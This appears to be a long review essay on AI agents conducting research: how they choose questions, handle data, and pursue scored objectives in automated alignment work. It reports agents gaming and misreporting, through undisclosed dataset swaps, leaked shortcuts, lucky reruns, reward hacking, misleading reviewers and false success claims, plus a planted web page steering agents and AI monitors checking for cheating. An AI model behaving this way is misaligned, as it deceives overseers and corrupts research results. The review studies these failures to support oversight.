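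Two further AI models then read each final paper twice and scored it from 1 to 10 as a submission to a strong venue. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average of 5.4 and judged all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave an average of 4.1, and in its ten reviews it judged the paper clearly good enough for a workshop three times and borderline seven times. Both models scored the papers highest on correctness and lower on novelty and generality. They rated the research questions themselves 3.2 and 3.4 on a five-point scale. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the models judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design, and an agent can carry out such a study without error and still learn little from it.

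No human expert has scored the papers, and Fujimura did not calibrate the AI scores against human decisions. Fujimura also departed from the registered plan, which called for five new runs after a pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and cancel the fifth new run. This is a mild form of the post-hoc selection that the experiment was meant to avoid, though Fujimura discloses it in the paper and includes every run that took place. A bigger limitation is that every run used the critic, the reviewer and the six steps, so the experiment can't show what any of them contributed.

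*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a physics laboratory in which agents have more power than this critic did. They can reject research questions and stop or redirect one another's investigations. In one case, an experiment on diamond agreed with the agents' prediction, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and redesigned the experiment without loosening their criteria for success. Agents can therefore act as a check on other agents' work when the system gives them the authority, at least where the fault is scientific.

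### What agents propose in bulk

Five runs of one system are weak evidence about agents in general. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) covers 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas in 12 fields. An earlier version covered nearly 38,000 ideas, all in AI and machine learning. The researchers gave agents sets of five published papers to start from. They tested four agent frameworks and a plain prompt, using five language models, and compared the resulting ideas with papers that people had written in the same areas.

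The agents' ideas were more alike than the human papers and stayed closer to the starting literature than later human work did. They also matched the direction of later human research less well. Splitting each idea into a question and a method showed that only 10.5% of ideas contained a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Agents mostly proposed new ways to answer questions that people had already asked. New questions were considerably more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

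A similar split appears in *Atria Dawn* (2026), in which the developers of an AI system describe their own use of agents. Agents proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, but in only 16.9% of those about goals or scope. This difference could reflect what the developers asked the agents to do as much as what the agents could do. The developers also found that the same agent explored far more broadly when researchers guided it with their own questions and preferences.

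The evidence on importance is weaker. The study of 219,655 ideas estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of similar papers, and the agents' ideas scored 21.3% lower than human follow-on papers. But this method only loosely predicted the actual citations of human papers, with a rank correlation of 0.155, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap was not statistically significant in mathematics. There was also no clear gap for GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the study, although its ideas still covered a narrower range than human work. If newer models follow that pattern, agents' ideas may come to match human work in importance but still cover a narrower range.

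The comparison is uneven because the human papers had been reconsidered by their authors and probably peer reviewed, whereas the agents' ideas were raw. The papers also came from a great many people, while the ideas came from five models. This second difference matters less than it seems to, since an organisation that automates research will probably also run many copies of a few models. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) used a more controlled design. It reconstructed the context that preceded a real paper, asked a model for an idea from the same context, and compared the two. The ideas of all nine main models clustered around combining and synthesising existing work, while the human ideas covered a wider range.

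Ding and colleagues point out that every idea in a pool can get a good novelty score even as the range of ideas narrows, because the score doesn't measure how much the ideas differ from one another. They also report that ideas which looked highly novel as proposals did not hold up when researchers carried them out.

One explanation for the narrowness is that agents follow a score. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that an agent cannot learn from any performance measure which direction to abandon or which result deserves a closer look, so an agent guided only by a measure tends to make small refinements to whatever currently works best. The paper proposes software that stores one researcher's taste and that the agent must consult on every decision about direction, so that a person's judgement still guides the research when the person is absent.

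### Many agents on the same projects

If each agent considers only a narrow range of projects, a large group of them will duplicate one another's work. Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices overlapped as much as if they had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects. When the same agents chose by a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

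Simple probability gives a sense of the difference. If k agents each pick at random from N equally likely projects, the expected number of different projects they cover is:

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

For 120 agents, this gives about 52 distinct projects when N is 60 and about 112 when N is 890. For 10,000 agents, the totals would be 60 and about 890, so nearly all the additional agents in the group with N = 60 would repeat work others were already doing. Real choices are less even, with a few popular problems and many that are rarely chosen, but the calculation shows why crowding wastes more work as the number of agents grows.

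In the random draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options, weights each by how much promising work it contains, and uses a short program to draw one. It repeats these steps within the chosen option until it reaches a single project. Agents that listed the options and then picked their favourite were not clearly more spread out across the field than agents given no help. This fits Fujimura's experience, because the six-step procedure also lists a wide range of questions and then takes the highest-scoring one. The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project it considers second-best, and Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much is lost as a result.

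Crowding affects safety as well as efficiency. In the earlier arithmetic, agents made 20,000 proposals, of which 2% were harmful. Suppose those proposals are really 60 projects, each repeated about 333 times and each with a 2% chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful proposals is still 400, but there is a 30% chance (0.98 to the power of 60) that none is harmful. Otherwise, about 333 agents pursue each harmful project. A reviewer could read all 60 projects, but this only helps if the copies agree on the details that matter. For example, two agents could both set out to find the sickest patients, but one could choose cost as its target while the other chose illness.

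Telling agents to be different doesn't reliably make them choose different approaches. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents training a language model as a team. Within an hour, all four had picked the same public dataset as their main source without testing it against any other, and the team's later attempts to diversify failed. Giving agents different starting ideas doesn't necessarily work either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) found that teams given five different human ideas still converged.

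Fantl's follow-up work also showed that outsiders can influence what agents study. Averroes Labs wrote a web page recommending the random draw, placed a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents, and tried about 50 versions. One change of title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Phrasing the advice as an order deterred agents, and OpenAI's agents often responded that a web page had no authority over their task. No OpenAI agent opened the page while doing a literature review. The page's purpose was benign, but it changed how agents picked their projects even though the person who had set the research area changed nothing.

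### A community of 936 agents

Agents might choose better questions if they could learn from one another, as scientists do. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes a twelve-week trial of that idea. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

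The starkest figures come from continual learning, the agents' largest line of work, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, but only 20% of the agent studies did. And 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves.

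However, those conferences had already selected the best human work, while the agent studies were unselected. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, most of which had presumably not been selected either. Two Gemini models, which did not see the authors' names, scored the human papers only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty. So the agents were less original, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which human papers are used for comparison.

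The same caution applies to the agents' strengths. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints.

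Some of the agents' habits would be good practice in any field. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing them. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that agents weren't just choosing questions they expected to yield positive results. They were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

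In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Agents were much better reviewers when they ran the code than when they only read the text. Those that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. That is a reason to trust Fujimura's reviewer, which reran each study, more than the two outside models, which only read the papers.

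### Dull questions and dangerous ones

The evidence that agents choose a narrower range of questions is fairly strong, because it comes from several methods and many models. The claim that they choose less important questions depends on citation estimates and AI judges, and the claim that they choose questions whose answers are built into the study's design depends mainly on the reviews of Fujimura's five papers. All three faults waste effort, but none of these studies tested whether an agent would choose a question that could hurt people.

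Fujimura's runs come closest, since the instructions included rules on security, privacy and data about people, and the sixth step ended with a safety check. But Fujimura reports no results from the check. All 77 candidates concerned society or the environment, the areas the instructions had pointed the agent to, so the harmless topics are weak evidence of good judgement. None of the seven scores measures harm. A method for identifying individuals from supposedly anonymous public records could score well on impact, novelty and feasibility, and would need only open data and a laptop.

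An agent that stays close to its starting papers is less likely to come across a new kind of danger by accident, but if those papers are about breaking into software, it will probably propose another way to break into software. Screening the research goals that people submit would catch some of these proposals, though an innocent goal can still lead an agent to a harmful question.

Fujimura is more optimistic about how delegation affects human control. On this view, when an agent chooses the question, humans still choose the area, and that choice becomes "small, explicit and testable". The argument has some merit. CarCorp's aim changed over months of meetings without anyone debating the ethics of the final version, whereas the instruction that moved Fujimura's agent to societal problems is a single sentence on record. Anyone can read it, change it and run the agent again.

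But the effects of an easily stated choice can still be hard to foresee. Fujimura needed 13 runs to find a setting that worked, and the description of the readers and the choice of model also seemed to affect the questions. The person who writes the sentence also decides much less than the people at CarCorp did, because the agent chooses the data sources and targets that they argued about.

The claim is useful mainly because it can be tested, and a similar test could check whether an agent proposes dangerous questions. Someone could give the same agent twenty area settings, including some in hazardous fields, and read the candidate questions before any experiment starts. Fujimura's agents wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions per run in about an hour, so twenty settings would yield at least 300 in roughly a day of machine time.

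## What happens when an AI agent chooses or makes the data

To answer a research question, an agent can pick an existing dataset, alter one, or write its own examples. People who prepare data by hand, as most of the AutoML users did, notice faults as they work. It therefore matters which of those faults an agent could find from the files.

### What a curator asks

A careful curator asks where the data came from, whether the project may use it, whom it leaves out, and whether the answers have leaked into it.

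An agent can learn something about where data came from by reading the files. In the care project, it could work out from the column names, dates and any notes stored with the table that the payments came from insurance claims. But suppose doctors at one clinic enter a diabetes code whenever they order a blood test for diabetes, because insurers won't pay for the test otherwise. The clinic's billing staff would know this, and an analyst could find out by phoning them. An agent could ask too, if it had a way to reach them and some reason to be suspicious.

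Whether a project may use data depends even less on what the file contains. An agent can read a licence and spot names or dates of birth, but two tables that look the same can differ in law if only one hospital's patients agreed to research. At CarCorp, an agent could not have learned from a credit score of 487 that the law required consent. Fujimura's agents gave up questions when access was restricted, but access is not restricted for data that anyone can download, even if a project may not lawfully use it.

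An agent can check coverage by counting the groups that a table records and comparing the totals with a census. But the table has no rows for people who never got an appointment, and it may have no column for the characteristic that matters. Published research has similar gaps. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that search tools return published positive results, and that an AI system could build thousands of hypotheses on them before failed replications correct the record. If many agents also use the same few open datasets, they will share those datasets' gaps.

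Leakage is the easiest of the four to check by machine, because much of it is visible in code. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a tool that reads code without running it and, with 92.9% accuracy, catches three kinds of leak: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of one test set, and preparing all the data together before splitting it. The discharge date in the hospital example is a leak only because of when clerks fill it in, so such a tool would probably miss it. The same paper treats poor representation of groups as a separate problem, so a project can pass a leakage check and still represent some groups poorly.

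People don't set a high standard here. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a survey that had found 648 papers affected by leakage across 30 fields by mid-2024. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 45% of MRI studies had procedures consistent with leakage. I expect agents to overtake people fairly soon on checks that need only the files, if they haven't already. Checks on provenance, permission and coverage look harder to automate, and faults in these areas are more likely to hurt someone outside the project.

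### Two AI scientists and an invented puzzle

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, handle data and results. Agent Laboratory carries out a research idea with as much or as little human help as the user wants. The systems' underlying models might have memorised existing datasets, so the researchers invented a puzzle. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

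The first test examined how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which methods are scored. The researchers made 20 versions of the puzzle at five levels of difficulty and gave them random five-letter names. Each system had to choose four, seeing only each version's name and best existing score, which was higher for easier versions. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. Without the scores, the figure was 79.6%. The AI Scientist named benchmarks in 350 of 1,000 research plans, and 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it saw no scores.

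Names and scores don't help much in judging which versions are representative, so the systems had no good way to choose. A person would probably have asked for more information or opened the files before taking the top four.

To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test answers. Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no case of this. (In a talk about the work, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, said that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper's results don't support that.)

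They also found that in five runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of the resulting Agent Laboratory papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too. In the care project, this would be like replacing the hospital's patient records with invented ones because the real table was slow to load, then reporting the accuracy without disclosing the change. People who don't know the agent swapped the data can't ask where the new data came from or whom it leaves out.

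For metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for examples with more kinds of shape:

SWA = Σ (number of different shapes in example i × 1 if correct, 0 if not) ÷ Σ (number of different shapes in example i)

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. The researchers could push the first measure below the second by mislabelling 30% of the test examples that contained all four shapes, and they could do the reverse with colours. A system could therefore make its results look better by reporting whichever measure was higher.

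Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed them. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it substituted measures such as training loss. These choices look careless rather than self-serving, but a user who had asked for a particular measure would be no better off.

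The clearest failure was post-hoc selection. Both systems use an automated scorer to decide which experiments to develop or report. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst, with the training, validation and test results all giving the same order. They then reversed the test results and left the training and validation results unchanged. A scorer that ignored test results would have kept choosing the same experiments. The table covers 200 trials per system in each condition.

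| System | Chose the best in training, original results | Chose the best in training, test results reversed | Chose the worst in training, original results | Chose the worst in training, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A test set shows how a model will do on new cases only if nobody has used that test set to choose the model. If a team picks the model with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy, and the error grows with the number of models tried. Suppose a team uses 1,000 examples to test models that each have a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of five will look about 1.7 points better than it is, and the best of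 100 about 3.6 points better, though a person rarely has the patience to try that many.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch these faults. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. They inserted some faults by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data and altering the logs to match.

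| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research that an AI system conducts by itself, and the case for this seems strong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper reviewed by both humans and AI. An AI reviewer suspected a data leak after reading the text, but an expert had to trace how the code used the test data to confirm it. The expert also found another error that the AI reviewer had missed.

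Still, an accuracy of 74% would produce many false alarms in practice. Even with logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one submission in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct. A newer model would probably do better, but no auditor can find a step that the logs omit. Ding and colleagues also caution that publishing files does not by itself expose leakage or unreported tuning.

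### Newer agents

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on later systems. The AI Scientist wrote its code with o3-mini, which is now far out of date, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* fairly points out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. However, several 2026 studies looked for related faults in other ways and still found them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. The agents wrote 135 papers, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 of them, the paper didn't match its code. In 23, the agent used data during development that it was supposed to hold back. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed.

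Those verdicts came from a single AI judge, which was also GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many. They also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The agents had mostly lost track of where their numbers came from, and searching the files for each number would not reveal this provenance failure.

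Agents also take advantage of leaks that are already in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents tables with planted shortcuts. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a person or a device, and the target was:

y = β·x + b + noise

A model can legitimately learn β·x from the features x. The offset b differs for each entity and is unrelated to the features, so a model can get it only by looking up the same entity's other rows. This lookup worked on the public test set, which had the same entities as the training data, but not on a hidden test set with different entities. Judges found that agents exploited this shortcut in 82.5% of runs on this task. Across all three tasks the rate was 57.1%, and a written warning against such shortcuts lowered it by only 6.2 percentage points.

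Whether a lookup like this is cheating depends on how people will use the model. A hospital that wants forecasts for its current patients has good reason to use their past records, but a model built that way will perform worse on new patients. An agent can't tell from the table alone which use is intended. This ambiguity is a weaker excuse in the runs where the prompt warned against overlapping entities, and most of the agents showed that they recognised the problem in the large majority of runs where they cheated.

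Post-hoc selection persists in stronger models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes two agents that struggled to invent a training method. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

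*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that whether agents analyse data selectively depends on both the model and the context. AI reviewers in the study judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses to be sound, but that doesn't rule out selective reporting. An agent can run 20 defensible analyses and still make a biased choice about which one to report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) likewise found that many reports built on a selective search passed a review of their methods.

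### When the model writes its own training data

An agent can also do without an outside dataset. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct solutions, and people usually assemble those problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write them instead. Training repeats five steps:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short program and an input for it.
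2. **Validate.** A Python interpreter runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain banned software packages or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, the output becomes part of the task.
3. **Solve.** The same model tries to recover a missing part. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
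4. **Reward.** The interpreter checks the answer, and the solver earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the model in both roles, and the valid tasks join the store of examples for the next round.

If the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it solves the task in seven of eight, the proposer receives 0.125. Training therefore favours tasks the model can only just solve.

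The researchers started the process with one example, a program that returns its input. Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems people had selected scored 48.6.

While working on a task, a version based on Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This worried Zhao and colleagues, who call it an "uh-oh moment". A few odd passages from a small model are weak evidence that it had any such aim, since language models learn from human writing about machines outsmarting people. But none of the five steps would have caught the passage if it had reflected a real aim. The interpreter checks answers, and the list of banned packages protects the computer that runs the programs. The researchers say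 they did not address how to manage such a system safely and that it still needs oversight.

Under this arrangement, a curator would have less need to ask about permission, because the tasks contain no medical records, and would already know where the tasks came from. Coverage would be harder to judge, because nobody has decided what the tasks should cover and the reward depends only on difficulty. A task that is pointless or teaches something harmful could still receive a reward of 0.75.

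People still choose the starting model, the three types of task, the reward formula and the tests that measure progress. Their most important choice is probably the verifier. A Python interpreter can check answers reliably, which is one reason why, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes, most research of this kind stays within code and mathematics. The care project has no equivalent verifier, because no program can determine how ill a patient is.

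Later systems have started to loosen these limits. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to long tasks in which an agent operates software, and the system generates both the tasks and their verification. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, its larger model scored 59.67 for completed tasks, only about three points below the 62.65 that the same kind of model scored after training on the full set of human-written tasks. People still chose the apps, but they no longer had to write the tasks.

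Other successors change where the right answers come from. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a system called Agent0 trains on the answer that most of its own attempts agree on, while one called SPICE takes questions and reference answers from documents. A majority vote is a much weaker check than running a program. If a model makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, training treats that mistake as the correct answer. Using documents avoids this problem, but it matters again who wrote them and what they leave out.

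Even the starting model may become optional. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a learner starts with random settings and trains only on the output of programs that another model proposes, yet it gets better at predicting natural data as computing power increases. However, *SE-Bench* (2026) found that the original method, Absolute Zero, scored zero on a test of absorbing new knowledge. A different training method recovered 22.5% using tasks the model had written for itself, so the fault lay in the training method rather than in the tasks.

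AI companies now use models to generate and filter training data, and Owen and Bye list dataset creation among the research tasks that AI can already perform. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass automated screening. People reading a random sample could also miss harmful examples if they are rare. If one example in 1,000 were harmful, a reader who could always recognise it would have about a 26% chance of finding one in a random sample of 300. The reader would need to check about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance.

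## Who writes the objective, and what agents do with it

The model in Absolute Zero wrote its own training tasks, but people had written the rule that scored them. This is the usual arrangement, and the scoring rule matters more as agents test more methods. A researcher who tests four methods will probably look at how each one works and can reject the highest-scoring one if it looks wrong. An agent that tests hundreds keeps whichever scores highest, and nobody has time to read the rest.

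Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one method in a hundred exploits a flaw in the measure and scores almost perfectly without solving the problem. The chance that a search of n methods includes at least one of these is:

1 − 0.99^n

The chance that the pool contains an exploit is about 4% with four methods and about 95% with 300. An exploit in the pool will usually rank first because it outscores every legitimate method. A flaw that rarely affected research done by hand can therefore determine the result of an automated search.

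Something similar happens in drug design. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a program that searched for new antibiotics using a fixed set of objectives. The program increased the molecules' predicted activity against bacteria, but they scored much lower on resemblance to usable drugs. The objectives didn't include this resemblance, which a chemist would have cared about.

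### Weak teachers and strong students

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and much of it has no obvious score. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that does have one. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

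Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and "achieved" is the accuracy it reaches with only the teacher's help. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model gets to 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher.

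The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing and model fees. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 to 79.4%. The comparison was uneven because the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and share code, but those advantages would have to be large to explain a gap that size.

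The agents did almost no problem formulation. People chose the question, the two models, the datasets and the score. They also removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and edited the data to remove patterns an agent could exploit. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company picked this problem because it has a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations.

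### What the score left out

Despite those precautions, the agents found ways to raise the score without achieving what it was meant to measure (reward hacking). On a set of maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others retrained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, or used the returned scores to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

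The agents could submit results as often as they liked, and capping submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was as tight as about ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits came back.

Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works. It counts as cheating here only because the researchers wanted a method for situations where nobody can run such a test. The PGR formula doesn't capture that purpose, but a person working on the problem would know it without being told, or would at least ask.

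The standard defence is to test a method on data from a different source. This failed for the maths and coding shortcuts, because the new data contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which were harder to game, and recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but it may have missed others.

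The best method carried over to the other two tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78.) The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the larger model's preferences was too crude. They may be right, and this was one trial of one idea. Still, the PGR of 0.97 shows only that the agents had nearly solved the problem for one dataset and one pair of small models, not that they had solved weak-to-strong supervision in general.

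### A harder measure to game

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a much more defensive measure. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

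The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and calculated what share of it the new method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would get the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43%. If it made no progress on the third, it would get zero, however well it did on the others.

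Agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. An AI monitor read their code before training, and an evaluator rejected any model whose general abilities had clearly dropped. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, which made it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On a hidden benchmark that no agent had optimised for, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better on almost every failure and conversation length when tested with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving.

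These tests are much more convincing than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, but they have gaps. The check on general ability was lenient. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the models still passed because the test was too small to distinguish the drops from noise. The later gains on the leaderboard may also have brought little real improvement. On deception, the winning method did no better in the Petri audit than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the audit score (lower is safer) was 8.7 before training, 2.5 for the mid-leaderboard method and 2.1 for the winner. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only these two failures and treat the value of the later gains as an open question.

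One team optimised a weaker measure, a single prompt-injection benchmark, and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one related benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on another, so it had learned to pass one test. Three teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, produced 1,188 proposals. On average, their winning methods made almost no difference on the tests they hadn't optimised for.

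The clearest example of how much one rule can matter is a larger run in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. People had added a rule that rejected any model that refused more harmless requests than the original did.

| Behaviour | Gap closed by the best accepted model | Gap closed by the highest-scoring rejected model |
|---|---|---|
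| Harassment or hate | 32.5% | 88.3% |
| Sycophancy or encouraging delusions | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Help with harmful activities | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Overall score, all ten behaviours | 21.6 | 48.0 |

Without the rule, the model in the right-hand column would have won easily, and the researchers would have had a model that looked safer but refused ordinary questions. Of the 73 models that the evaluator rejected, 69 broke this rule. The researchers wrote it in advance because they knew from people's experience with earlier models that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. Once somebody had put that knowledge into the measure, the evaluator could apply it at a scale no human reviewer could match.

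### How often the agents cheated

An AI monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

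This averages about four attempts per alignment failure, so the low percentage doesn't mean a typical project had none. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it says this may not be true of future models.

The rate also probably depends on whether agents can get a good score honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The agents in the August study could nearly always improve their scores legitimately. An agent whose problem has no good solution, or none within its budget, may behave more like the models given impossible tasks.

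### Did human ideas help?

The August study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

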